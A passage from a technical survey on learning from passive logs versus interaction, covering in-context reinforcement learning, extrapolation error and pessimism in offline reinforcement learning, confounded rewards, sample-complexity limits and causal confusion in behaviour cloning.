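The details of the prompt mattered considerably. The researchers wrote ten candidate prompts for each condition and kept the one that worked best on the two familiar features. The expert in the examples always tested colour, shape and texture in that order, so the model had seen tests of the third feature, though only unsuccessful ones. When the expert instead stopped testing once it had found the correct feature, a prompt without texture games contained no texture tests, and the model did far worse when texture was correct.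 Chinchilla could apply a demonstrated procedure to a new answer, which is a more limited ability than devising a procedure.

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that active learning is often more efficient than passive learning in people, animals and machines. They add that learners can struggle when they see only good behaviour and nobody corrects their deviations from it. Their causal graphs were small and had no feedback loops, and the agents had exactly the right inputs and outputs for each environment. Whether the approach works without these simplifications is an open question.

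### Learning from records of learning

In the experiments described so far, the researchers wrote the expert's method of experimenting by hand. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, took this method from reinforcement learning algorithms instead. They ran an algorithm from scratch on many separate tasks and saved everything it did, including its early failures. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each action from all the observations, actions and rewards before it.

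The model is trained by behaviour cloning, with a long context, on records of a learning algorithm's actions and rewards. Because the algorithm improves over each record, an accurate model must predict slightly better behaviour than its context contains. In a new task, the model starts with an empty history, adds its own actions and rewards, and can improve without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

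In a test with a ten-armed bandit, the log came from an algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound), which pulls the arm with the highest value of

average reward so far + C × √(ln t / n)

where t is the number of pulls so far, n is the number of pulls of that arm, and C is a constant. The second term favours arms that the algorithm has rarely tried. In training, the rewards were usually on odd-numbered arms. In testing they were usually on even-numbered arms, and the model still did nearly as well as UCB itself.

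Laskin and colleagues also used a dark room, a 9-by-9 grid in which the agent knows its own position but not the goal's. In a harder version, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 combinations of key and door appeared in training, and the model came close to the best possible score on mostly new ones. It needed a context of two to four episodes to do this. It also learned new tasks from less experience than the original algorithm, though that algorithm eventually scored slightly higher.

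The most informative comparison was with an otherwise identical model trained only on the behaviour of fully trained experts. This model failed to explore in most of the environments. When its context began with a half-competent player's episodes, it improved slightly and then levelled off, whereas the model trained on learning histories kept improving until it was nearly optimal. Both models learned passively with the same loss, so the difference came from their training data.

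### Separating the example from the answer

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, used logged data in another way to train a model that explores. Each training example for their Decision-Pretrained Transformer contains recorded interactions with a task, a current situation and the best action in that situation. The recorded interactions can be random. The best action comes from someone who knows the task, but it is only the prediction target and never appears in the context.

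This separation removes the source of self-delusion, because the actions in the context carry no hidden information if whoever chose them knew only the earlier record. Lee and colleagues call such data compliant. They prove that a model that fits its training data perfectly will be the same whichever compliant method produced the data, provided the methods cover the same possibilities.

The model then chooses an action by sampling from its prediction of the best one, which amounts to Thompson sampling. On five-armed bandits it matched both Thompson sampling and UCB, although nobody had trained it to explore. In a dark room with goals it had not seen in training, it received records of random wandering that averaged a total reward of 1.1, and it averaged 61.5. It could also outperform the algorithm that produced its data. In one set of bandits, related arms had related rewards, and the model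 learned to exploit this even though the algorithm had ignored it.

The method needs the right answer for every training task. Lee and colleagues found that answers from another trained agent worked nearly as well, but a plain log of office work contains neither. Like Thompson sampling, such labels would also not solve the handbook problem. Someone who knows the current version never searches, so a model trained on that person's answers would not use the search tool either. A model trained on the learning histories of people who did search could copy the search.

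### Results from 2025 and 2026

Bandits and dark rooms are very simple tasks, and later work has tried to scale up both methods. *Vintix* (2025) trained one model on learning histories from several kinds of control task. The model corrected its behaviour on tasks from its training data, but there was only preliminary evidence that it could adapt to altered tasks.

In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) switched to the Decision-Pretrained Transformer and trained it on 209 tasks in ten domains, including robot control, driving and the heating of buildings. They tested it on 46 further tasks from the same domains. In eight of the ten domains, the model did about as well when it started with no information as when it received an expert's demonstrations. In the other two, which both involve robotic manipulation, it did worse without the demonstrations. Polubarov and colleagues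 conclude that such models are good at using what they know but still limited in exploring. The model also can't transfer to a new domain, because each group of tasks has its own input and output layers.

*Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) casts doubt on whether language models that improve over repeated attempts are doing reinforcement learning. In simulated science tasks and programming problems, a history that the model had built up through its own trial and error helped no more than a set of attempts without this build-up. The attempts didn't have to be correct, but they did have to be real attempts at the same task, and random valid actions led to much worse results. The models seem to have used earlier attempts mainly as examples to imitate, so a language model that improves with more attempts in its context has not necessarily learned to experiment.

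### When the log's author knew no more than the log shows

These results are compatible with the argument about self-delusion in predictors, which applies only when the log's author had information that the log doesn't show. In every success described above, the log's author had little or no such information.

| Log | What the author of the actions knew beyond the record | Behaviour in new tasks |
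|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs, experiment phase (Lampinen and colleagues) | Nothing, because the routine ignores the graph | Experiments and uses the results |
| Bandit records from UCB (Laskin and colleagues) | Nothing, because the formula uses only past pulls and rewards | Explores nearly as well as UCB |
| Dark-room learning histories (Laskin and colleagues) | Some of what it had learned outside the visible history | Explores and improves |
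| Dark-room experts (Laskin and colleagues) | The position of the goal | Mostly fails to explore |
| Random interactions (Lee and colleagues) | Nothing | Explores like Thompson sampling |

The dark-room learning histories meet the condition only roughly. The algorithm that produced them explored with 100 copies at once and learned from all of them, but each history recorded only one copy. A copy could head for a goal that only another copy had found. This did little visible harm, probably because reaching the goal brings an unmistakable reward, so the model's observations soon outweigh any false inference from its own steps.

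The dark-room experts resemble the expert who knows which box holds the prize, since they walk straight to a goal that isn't in the record. Laskin and colleagues attribute the failure of the model that copied these experts to the absence of learning in its data. They did not test whether the model also treated its own steps as evidence of where the goal was. Both explanations fit the result, and both trace the failure to data from experts who already knew where the goal was.

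*Vintix II* may also depart from the condition. Polubarov and colleagues produced their records by adding varying amounts of noise to the actions of trained demonstrators. Because of that training, the noisy actions still carry some information about the task. This could contribute to the model's weak exploration, but the experiments don't separate it from other causes, such as task difficulty.

Treating recorded actions as evidence is sometimes useful. Lee and colleagues trained a second model on records that mixed random actions with expert ones. It did better than the original model at choosing an action from someone else's partly expert records, because a frequent action in those records was likely to be a good one. The same inference would mislead a model reading its own earlier actions.

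### How much recorded data meets the condition

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what people write down. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the text used to train language models includes many scientific articles and accounts of debugging, which describe interventions, outcomes and explanations. They don't estimate how much of this text was written by people who knew only what it shows, which is the share that matters here.

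Some passive data probably does record people learning by experiment. A programmer who posts each step of a search for a bug, including the failed guesses, produces something close to a learning history. Such text can also be constructed deliberately. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) fine-tuned language models on bandit records that explained each choice with the full UCB calculation behind it.

The author of a polished article usually knows how the experiment turned out before writing the first sentence, and may have left out failed attempts. The choice of experiment then reflects results that the reader never sees. Articles also tend to state their findings before describing the work that led to them, whereas an agent has to act before it knows the result. *CausalNTP* (2026) found, in a formal model of this kind of mismatch, that ordinary next-token prediction alone does not produce causal predictors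 when the order of information differs between training and use.

Explanations can make up for missing information, but only if the reader could have inferred them from the same text. In the wand game, an explanation such as "the correct feature is shape" follows from results already in the record, and Chinchilla could write similar explanations after its own experiments. If every employee in the handbook log had typed "version 4 is current, as announced at the meeting", with the right number each time, before opening the file, the log would include the reason for each choice. But a model trained on that log would learn to write the same sentence with a random version number, citing a meeting it had not attended.

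## The view that no log covers what an agent will do

To outperform the people in its log, an agent must sometimes do something they did not. Even a log with no hidden information gives the agent little evidence about what would happen if it did.

### The argument from experience

Silver and Sutton accept that imitating people can produce a competent system. They doubt that imitation alone can produce a superhuman one in most important fields, because new theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries lie outside anything people have written down. They add that strong models have already used most of the human data that could improve them, or soon will. A fixed procedure for generating synthetic data would also fall behind as the model improved. Experience doesn't run out this way, because a stronger agent reaches new situations and collects new data from them.

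Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes formal proofs and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 human-written proofs, then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning with a proof checker. This shows that interaction can add a great deal to a log, but not that it can replace one, since AlphaProof started from human proofs.

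Silver and Sutton also argue that agents need experience to correct inherited mistakes. A model trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making predictions, running experiments and revising their ideas. Silver and Sutton call a model that cannot do this an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge. They also want rewards to come from measured consequences, such as exam results or the strength of a material, because a person who rates an action before seeing its effects cannot reward a good strategy that looks bad.

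Both researchers have illustrated the argument in talks with a video of a baby exploring its toys, as Physics World and NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) report. But a log can also record the consequences of actions, including rewards, so the case against logs depends in part on how well a learner can use rewards that another agent received.

### Values for actions nobody took

Offline reinforcement learning means learning a reward-maximising policy from a fixed log that includes rewards. Unlike behaviour cloning, it can in principle outperform the people in the log by favouring actions that led to high rewards and by combining the good first half of one record with the good second half of another.

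Many of these methods estimate a value Q(s, a), the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible afterwards. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Each step in the log consists of a situation s, an action a, a reward r and the next situation s′. Q-learning, the standard method, uses it to make the update

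Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

where α sets the size of the change and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′. The log supplies r and s′, but the maximum includes actions that nobody ever took in s′. The network's values for those actions are guesses based on other actions and situations, and the maximum favours whichever guess is too high.

Suppose ten untried actions all have a true value of 0, and the network's guesses have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The largest of the ten guesses is then 1.54 on average. The update passes this error back to the action that led to s′.

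The error can also compound over repeated updates. Because a network uses the same parameters for many actions, raising the value of a logged action often raises its estimates for untried ones. Suppose those estimates rise by the same amount as the logged action's value and keep their original errors. Suppose also that all rewards are 0, γ is 0.99, and each update replaces the old value (α = 1). Each update then adds 1.54 to the current value and multiplies the result by 0.99.

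| Number of updates | Estimated value (true value 0) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 100 | 97 |
| No limit | 152 |

The final error is about a hundred times the initial one. An agent that could interact would take the overvalued action, receive no reward, and lower its estimate. Overestimates can even help such an agent by leading it to try unfamiliar actions. An offline learner can't try the action, so it never sees the result that would correct its estimate.

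Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this problem extrapolation error. They trained a standard algorithm called DDPG to control a simulated one-legged robot, using three different logs and no interaction:

- The full history of an agent that had trained for a million steps, with a lot of random noise added to its actions.
- The experience of an agent that was learning at the same time, so that both agents trained on identical data.
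- A million steps from a fully trained expert.

With every log, the offline learner performed much worse than the agent that had produced the data. When both agents trained on the same data, the gap appeared in every trial. With the expert's log, the learner soon preferred actions that the expert hadn't taken, its value estimates grew rapidly, and it failed to learn the task. Good demonstrations didn't protect the learner, because they contained few examples of bad actions and their results.

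### A passive copy of an active learner

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) examined the case of identical data in more detail. They took the idea from a 1963 psychology experiment by Held and Hein, in which two young animals received the same visual input but only one controlled the movements that produced it. Only that animal developed adequate vision.

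In the machine version, which Ostrovski and colleagues call tandem learning, an active and a passive agent have the same design but different random starting parameters. The active agent plays a video game and learns from its experience using a form of Q-learning. The passive agent trains on the same batches of data in the same order, but plays only when the researchers test it. The researchers ran the experiment on 57 Atari games, with 200 million steps of training per game.

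The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that was enough for the active agent. Halfway through training, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent also overestimated some values by a growing margin.

Inflated maxima explained only part of the performance gap. When the researchers computed the passive agent's training targets from the active agent's values, both networks learned from the same data and targets. The overestimation disappeared, but most of the gap remained, and only the active agent learned to play well.

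In a second, stricter version of the experiment, the researchers trained one agent normally for part of the time and then copied it exactly. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy continued to learn from the original's games. The copy started out skilled and learned from data that its own initial policy had produced, but it soon played badly in all but the easiest games. This happened even when the researchers replaced Q-learning with ordinary regression on the total rewards that followed each action. This method takes no maximum during training, and it predicted the rewards of the logged actions well. But the agent chose actions by comparing their values, and its values for rarely taken actions were often wrong.

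Several other results also point to missing information about alternative actions:

| Change to the experiment | Effect on the gap between the agents |
|---|---|
| The active agent takes random actions more often | Smaller |
| The passive agent can draw on a longer history | Somewhat smaller, mostly by delaying the decline |
| The passive agent makes more updates on the same data | Larger |
| The passive agent learns the active agent's values for all actions | Much smaller, and closed in some games |
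| 10–20% of the passive agent's data comes from its own play | Much smaller |
| Half of its data comes from its own play | Eliminated |

The last two rows are the best evidence for Silver and Sutton's position, because the amount of data in each batch stayed the same and only the source of the data changed. An agent's own play is especially informative because it tests the actions the agent currently overrates.

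Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed set of data unless something strongly constrains the learner, and their agents had no such constraint. They note that other researchers had obtained strong offline results on Atari using all 200 million steps of a training run, whereas the agents in the main experiment learned from only the latest million. The result also doesn't apply directly to behaviour cloning. A cloned policy gives rarely taken actions a low probability, so errors in estimating their value don't make it choose them.

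### When logged rewards mislead

Rewards can also mislead a learner about actions that appear thousands of times in the log. Suppose a drug raises the survival rate from 0.90 to 0.95 in mild cases of a disease and from 0.30 to 0.50 in severe cases. Half the patients have mild cases. Doctors can see how severe each case is, and treat 10% of mild cases and 90% of severe ones. The log records the treatment and the outcome but not the severity. The expected numbers for 2,000 patients are as follows.

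| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 95 of 100 survive | 810 of 900 survive |
| Severe | 450 of 900 survive | 30 of 100 survive |
| All patients | 545 of 1,000 survive | 840 of 1,000 survive |

The drug helps both groups, but in the log the survival rate is 0.545 with treatment and 0.84 without it. Severity is a confounder because it affects both the doctors' choice and the outcome. An offline learner that maximises logged reward will produce a policy that never gives the drug.

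| Policy | Actual survival rate |
|---|---|
| Never treat, which looks best in the log | 0.60 |
| Treat half the patients at random, as a clone without access to severity would | 0.66 |
| The doctors' own policy | 0.69 |
| Treat everyone | 0.725 |

In this example, learning from the rewards leads to a worse policy than ignoring them and copying the doctors. A larger log would make the learner more certain of the wrong answer. If the log recorded severity, the learner could compare treated and untreated patients of equal severity and see that the drug helps. It could also discover this without knowing the severity, by choosing at random which patients get the drug.

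The self-delusion remains even if the handbook log includes a reward for each correct edit. Every file opening in the log led to a reward, so an offline learner will assign the full reward to opening any of the ten files, although an agent that picks one at random will rarely earn it. An agent that learned from its own attempts would get no reward nine times out of ten, and would soon have a reason to try the search tool.

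### Pessimism

The usual remedy for extrapolation error is to penalize actions that the log doesn't cover. In the example with ten untried actions, subtracting 3 from every guess would lower the expected maximum from 1.54 to −1.46. The learner would then usually choose a logged action known to be worth 0.

Fujimoto and colleagues used a stricter rule. Their method, BCQ, trains a second model to propose actions similar to those in the log, adjusts them slightly if at all, and chooses the one with the highest value. They prove that a simple version does at least as well as the policy that produced the log, if actions have predictable results and the agent starts in a situation in the log. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compared offline methods on several Atari games, using data from a single policy for each game. A version of BCQ did best, while the existing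 methods did worse than the policy that supplied their data.

In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) build the pessimism into the values themselves. For each situation in the log, their main version minimises

w × [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q of the logged actions] + ½ × (error in the Q-learning update)²

where the sum runs over all actions and w sets the strength of the pessimism. The logarithm is close to the largest value in the situation, so minimising it pushes down whichever action currently looks best. The next term pushes the logged actions back up. An action that looks good and is common in the log therefore changes little, while one that looks good but is missing from the log loses value.

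Kumar and colleagues prove that, if w is large enough, the learner's estimate of how well its policy will perform is very probably no higher than the policy's true performance. The learner can still overestimate the values of individual actions. Kumar and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse the learned policy can be than the one that produced the log, and this limit tightens as the log grows. The first result holds for values stored in a table and for some kinds of function approximation, but they leave a full analysis of deep networks to future work.

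In experiments, the method greatly reduced overestimation. On one log from a simulated hopping robot, its estimate was 11 points below the policy's true value. Training two networks and using the lower estimate, a common precaution, gave a value 15 million points too high, and taking the lowest of twenty estimates gave one about 2,500 points too high.

Conservative Q-Learning could also combine parts of different records. In a medium-sized maze with a log of imperfect routes, it scored 61 controlling a simulated four-legged robot, on a scale where 100 represents expert performance. Behaviour cloning and four other reinforcement learning methods scored 0. In a larger maze, Conservative Q-Learning scored only 16.

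Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address the opposite risk, that a pessimistic learner will undervalue good actions. Their updates use rewards from several logged steps instead of one, which keeps the values closer to those of the policy that produced the log and reduces the need for an extra penalty. They prove that the learned policy performs at least as well as the one that produced the log, and their method outperformed methods with one-step updates on a standard set of control tasks.

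Pessimism works by keeping the agent close to the log, so it also rules out good actions that nobody tried. Nobody searched in the original handbook log, so a pessimistic learner will give searching a low value for the same reason it gives one to deleting the files. It also won't correct the value of opening a file at random, because the log contains thousands of successful openings.

The drug example has the same problem, since both options appear a thousand times in the log. The guarantees assume that the recorded situation and action determine the chances of each outcome. That assumption fails when doctors respond to severity and the log omits it, and the learned policy can then be worse than the one the doctors followed.

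### When offline learning beats copying

Pessimistic learning can still be much better than behaviour cloning where the log contains enough variety. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared limits on how far each method can fall short of the best policy. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the limits are

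Cloning: (C − 1) × H + S × H / N

Offline reinforcement learning: √(C × S × H / N) + C × S × H / N

where S is the number of possible situations, H is roughly the number of steps that matter and N is the size of the log. C measures how poorly the log covers the best policy. It equals 1 if the best policy produced the log, and grows as the actions of that policy become rarer in the data.

The first term for cloning doesn't contain N, so a clone of a mediocre expert remains mediocre however large the log is. Both terms for offline reinforcement learning shrink as the log grows, so the learner can eventually find the best policy if the log covers it. But if C is exactly 1, no method can beat cloning in the worst case, because the only remaining errors occur in situations that the log doesn't contain.

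Even with near-perfect demonstrations, offline reinforcement learning can do better than cloning if only a few moments in a task are critical. A robot crossing a wide room can take many paths, but it has to steer precisely through the doorway. Offline reinforcement learning can use rewards to identify that most actions in the room are acceptable, while a clone is trained to reproduce the expert's exact choices everywhere.

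Kumar, Hong and colleagues tested both methods on simulated robot arms that had to grasp an object after opening a drawer, sometimes with other steps first. The table shows how often each method succeeded. The noisy logs were the same size as the expert logs but included failed attempts by an expert with random errors added.

| Task | Cloning, expert log | Conservative Q-Learning, expert log | The same after tuning | Conservative Q-Learning, noisy log |
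|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33% | 23% | 52% | 92% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 15% | 12% | 24% | 86% |

The offline method needed careful tuning to beat cloning on the expert logs, though the tuning required no new interaction. Noise made a much larger difference. Random errors act as small experiments that show what happens when the robot acts differently. Because they don't depend on hidden information, they don't confound the rewards.

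Most records of human work don't contain such experiments, because employees rarely open the wrong handbook at random and write down what happens. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) makes a related objection to the field's benchmarks. It reports that promising offline results almost always came from data produced by a noisy version of a nearly optimal policy, which Xiao, Lee and colleagues consider unrealistic. Such data particularly suit pessimistic methods, which stay close to the logged behaviour, because that behaviour is already close to the best.

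### How large a log would have to be

Xiao and colleagues also asked how much data a passive learner needs if someone has to choose the policy for collecting it before knowing anything about the environment. For a task with A possible actions at each step, S situations and H steps, the required number of episodes grows at least as fast as

A to the power of min(S − 1, H)

Suppose, for example, that a combination lock has a ten-digit code, shows whether each digit is right, and resets after a mistake. Someone who enters random digits gets all ten right about once in 10 billion attempts, so a log of random attempts would need to be about that long to reveal the whole code. A learner that can choose each attempt needs at most 100, because it can try up to ten values for the first digit, keep the one that works, and move on to the second.

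Xiao and colleagues prove that the number of episodes needed still grows exponentially even if the policy that collects the data is already close to optimal and the learner only has to halve the remaining shortfall. They also don't expect pessimism to bring a major improvement in the worst case. But passive learning remains practical if the task has few steps or few situations.

These results apply to a data-collecting policy that doesn't adapt to what it finds, but people do adapt. A log of someone working out the lock's code digit by digit, in perhaps a hundred attempts, would contain both the code and a method for finding it. The bound therefore doesn't rule out learning from records of earlier investigations, such as the learning histories that Laskin and colleagues used, though it does show how much of the work the original investigator has already done.

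A network can generalise across situations without seeing each one separately, but this isn't always enough. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) describes each situation and action by d numerical features. It makes two generous assumptions, that a weighted sum of the features gives the exact value of every possible policy and that the log covers all the features as evenly as possible. It shows that in some tasks that meet both assumptions, estimating the value of a given policy still requires on the order of (d/2)ᴴ samples, where H is the number of steps. With 10 features, this is about 10 million samples for a 10-step task and about 95 trillion for a 20-step task.

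If the task has only one step, ordinary regression works well under the same assumptions. In longer tasks, the learner estimates the value of each step from its estimate for the next one, and the errors can multiply. Wang and colleagues conclude that efficient offline learning needs either a log of behaviour close to that of the policy in question or much stronger assumptions about the features. Their examples show that a log can contain every relevant feature and still hold too little information about a new policy, although these are worst cases and real tasks may be easier.

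### Logs for language-model agents

Language-model agents face the same difficulty with far more possible actions, since an action can be any piece of text. Their advantage over the agents in the Atari experiments is that they were pretrained on many other records, which may include actions missing from a particular log. For example, a model fine-tuned on the handbook log may have already learned what a search tool does.

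*Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes two common ways to apply offline reinforcement learning to language models. One trains the model to predict the total discounted reward that followed each logged action, then makes actions with higher predicted rewards more likely. The other, Implicit Language Q-Learning, also estimates the value of each situation and favours actions whose predicted reward exceeds that value. The first resembles the regression that Ostrovski and colleagues tried on Atari, where the resulting policy failed even though the predictions were accurate for logged actions. It is unclear how far pretraining protects language models from the same outcome.

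Other recent methods keep the recorded histories but use a different source to judge new actions. *SAPD* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits recorded agent sessions into separate decisions. For each decision, the model reads the history up to that point and writes several possible next steps. A fixed teacher model then scores their plausibility, and training favours the steps that score higher than the others. Nobody carries out any of the proposed actions.

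This improved performance on household tasks in a text game, simulated online shopping and question answering with search. Each training step was at least 4.7 times faster than with a comparable method that used live environments. But a high score means only that the teacher would be relatively likely to take the action, and the action may still fail. Diao and colleagues had to add rules against repeating an action, because repetition could earn good scores without improving decisions. They also state that their method cannot supply histories that the student would encounter but that are missing from the log.

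*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps a small amount of interaction in training. The method first records a language model's attempts to solve programming problems over several turns and cuts them off at different points. The model in training then continues from each point by writing one new program and learns from the result. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, this raised the single-attempt success rates of two models with 8 billion parameters by up to 9.0 and 6.2 percentage points. The method matched two others that generated whole sessions during training.

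One new step was enough because programming in this setting is what Chen and colleagues call "one-step recoverable", meaning that a model can make up for a bad program by writing a better one on the next turn. Many other tasks don't allow this, including the handbook task if the only reply is "File saved".

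## Whether more information makes an imitator better or worse

Several of the failures described so far arose because the log left out something the expert knew. Recording more could address these failures, but extra inputs can also make a cloned policy worse, even when they are accurate and the log omits nothing important.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates how more information can make an imitator worse. Two neural networks learn to drive by behaviour cloning. One sees the full view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same view with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recorded driving well, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. This is causal confusion, which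 means relying on an input that correlates with the expert's action but does not cause it.

An invented example shows why training can favour the wrong rule. Suppose a log contains 10,000 video frames, and ten pedestrians each stand in front of the car for 100 frames. The driver brakes exactly when a pedestrian is there, and the light is on if the driver was braking in the previous frame.

| Pedestrian ahead | Light | Driver | Frames |
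|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Off | Brakes | 10 |
| Yes | On | Brakes | 990 |
| No | On | Does not brake | 10 |
| No | Off | Does not brake | 8,990 |

A policy that brakes when the light is on is wrong in 20 frames, while one that looks for pedestrians but misjudges one frame in a hundred is wrong in about 100. But when the first policy drives the car, the light is off at first, so the policy doesn't brake. The light therefore never comes on, and the car never stops for pedestrians.

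### When better prediction means worse driving

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect in five simulated tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the input. The tasks were MountainCar (getting an underpowered car out of a valley), Hopper (controlling a one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, a number in the corner of the screen showed the previous action. For comparison, they trained otherwise identical networks on the same demonstrations without the previous action.

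All the policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations held out of training. But the policies with the clue either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, the clue lowered the prediction loss on held-out demonstrations but also lowered the score in play.

De Haan and colleagues had planted this clue themselves, so they also reproduced results from a more natural case. Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, using 2.5 million frames from the game's own navigation system. Each network saw the road ahead and an overhead plan of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In some versions, the plan also showed the car's recent path.

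| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss on held-out driving | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Average distance between interventions | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions per 100 metres | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions per 100 metres | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The first row, which the paper labels "perplexity", is the average of −log p for the expert's action. If the logarithms are natural, the network with the path typically gave that action a probability of 43%, and the network without it 37%. Yet the network with the path covered about half as much distance as the other before it got stuck and the game had to take over. Results varied widely between runs, but the ranking was the same in a second pair of networks, whose overhead plan always had north at the top.

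Wang, Devin and colleagues say the network drove poorly because behaviour cloning overfit to the expert's data. De Haan and colleagues consider the result strong evidence of causal confusion, although the experiment doesn't show which feature of the path caused the error. Either way, a developer who chose between the two networks by how well they predicted held-out demonstrations would have chosen the worse driver. Held-out demonstrations contain only situations that the expert's actions produced, so they don't test how a policy behaves after its own mistakes.

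### Copying the previous action

In most of these examples, the misleading input reveals what the expert has just done. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call the resulting failure the copycat problem. They propose that it arises under two conditions:

- The expert's successive actions are strongly correlated.
- The learner can easily recover the expert's past actions from the observations it receives.

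For example, a driver waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action predicts every step correctly except the one where the driver releases the brake. When this policy controls the car, the car never sets off. A single image may not reveal the previous action, but two consecutive images often do, so a policy given a second image can learn to repeat that action.

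Wen and colleagues tested whether cloned policies for six simulated robots were repeating their earlier actions. They trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it, once on the expert's runs and once on runs of a cloned policy that saw the last two observations. The prediction error was about 3 to 39 times lower for the cloned policy, so its actions were much more repetitive than the expert's. Some cloned policies for a running robot never started to move. Across the six robots, the policies that repeated themselves most tended to earn the smallest share of the expert's reward.

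Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, ran a similar test on diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. Older policies that predict a single best action still repeated themselves more than the expert did, but in the diffusion policies, each action depended too little on the one before. The diffusion policies also got worse with a longer history, so an imitator can misuse history without copying its last action.

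### Finding the true causes by experiment

If a policy has n inputs, the expert could be acting on any subset of them, which gives 2ⁿ possibilities. De Haan and colleagues train one network for all of these subsets. At each training step, they blank out a random selection of inputs and tell the network which ones are missing. The trained network can then act on any chosen subset, but they still have to find the one the expert uses.

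There are two ways to choose among policies that use different subsets of the inputs. One is to ask the expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most. The other is to run the policies and compare their total rewards. Thirty inputs give more than a billion subsets, so the method assumes that each input adds or subtracts a fixed amount and estimates these amounts by linear regression.

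When it used trial runs, the method identified the true causes on MountainCar and Hopper and nearly matched the policies that lacked the clue after tens of episodes. For the Atari games, the researchers first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. The method then improved play in all three games, and it fully offset the harm from the clue in Pong and UpNDown. Expert queries helped on MountainCar and Hopper but not on Atari, perhaps because policies that agree more with the expert don't always earn more reward.

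The compression has to keep causes and misleading clues in separate numbers. Deliberately mixing the inputs in MountainCar lowered the score from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

De Haan and colleagues also checked whether statistics computed from the log could replace these experiments. A standard test treats an input as a cause if it still helps to predict the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. In MountainCar, the previous state and action almost completely determine the current state, so no input adds much. The information that the two true causes carried about the action fell from 0.377 to 0.013 bits and from 0.707 to 0.019 bits. For the misleading clue, it fell from 0.654 to 0.027 bits. By this test, none of the three appears to be a cause.

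*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that sets the starting state at random before each demonstration and needs neither rewards nor answers from the expert. The method keeps an input if some part of the starting state correlates with both that input and the expert's next few actions, and discards all other inputs. It discards a brake light, for example, because nobody has braked yet at the first step, so the light is unrelated to the car's starting position.

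Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations, this method keeps every true cause, though it may also keep some false ones. The proof assumes, among other things, that the expert responds only to information about the true state and does so within a fixed number of steps. In a simulated pole-balancing task, the method performed nearly as well as a policy whose misleading clue the researchers had covered by hand. It fell further short on a simulated two-jointed arm, probably because the image compression had not fully separated the inputs. The method also needs new demonstrations from random starting states, so it won't work on most existing logs.

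### Remedies that use only recorded data

Wen and colleagues can work from a fixed log because they assume in advance that the misleading clue is the previous action. One part of their network condenses recent observations into a short code, and another predicts the next action from it. An adversary network is trained to recover the previous action from the code, and the first part is trained to prevent this.

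Removing all information about the previous action would also remove information that helps predict the current one, because the two are usually similar. The adversary also receives the expert's current action, so the first part is trained to remove only what the current action doesn't already reveal about the previous one. A further penalty limits the total amount of information in the code.

The experts in the test knew the robots' velocities, while the learners saw only joint positions. The table gives average total rewards.

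| Robot | Cloning, one observation | Cloning, two observations | Two observations, full method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

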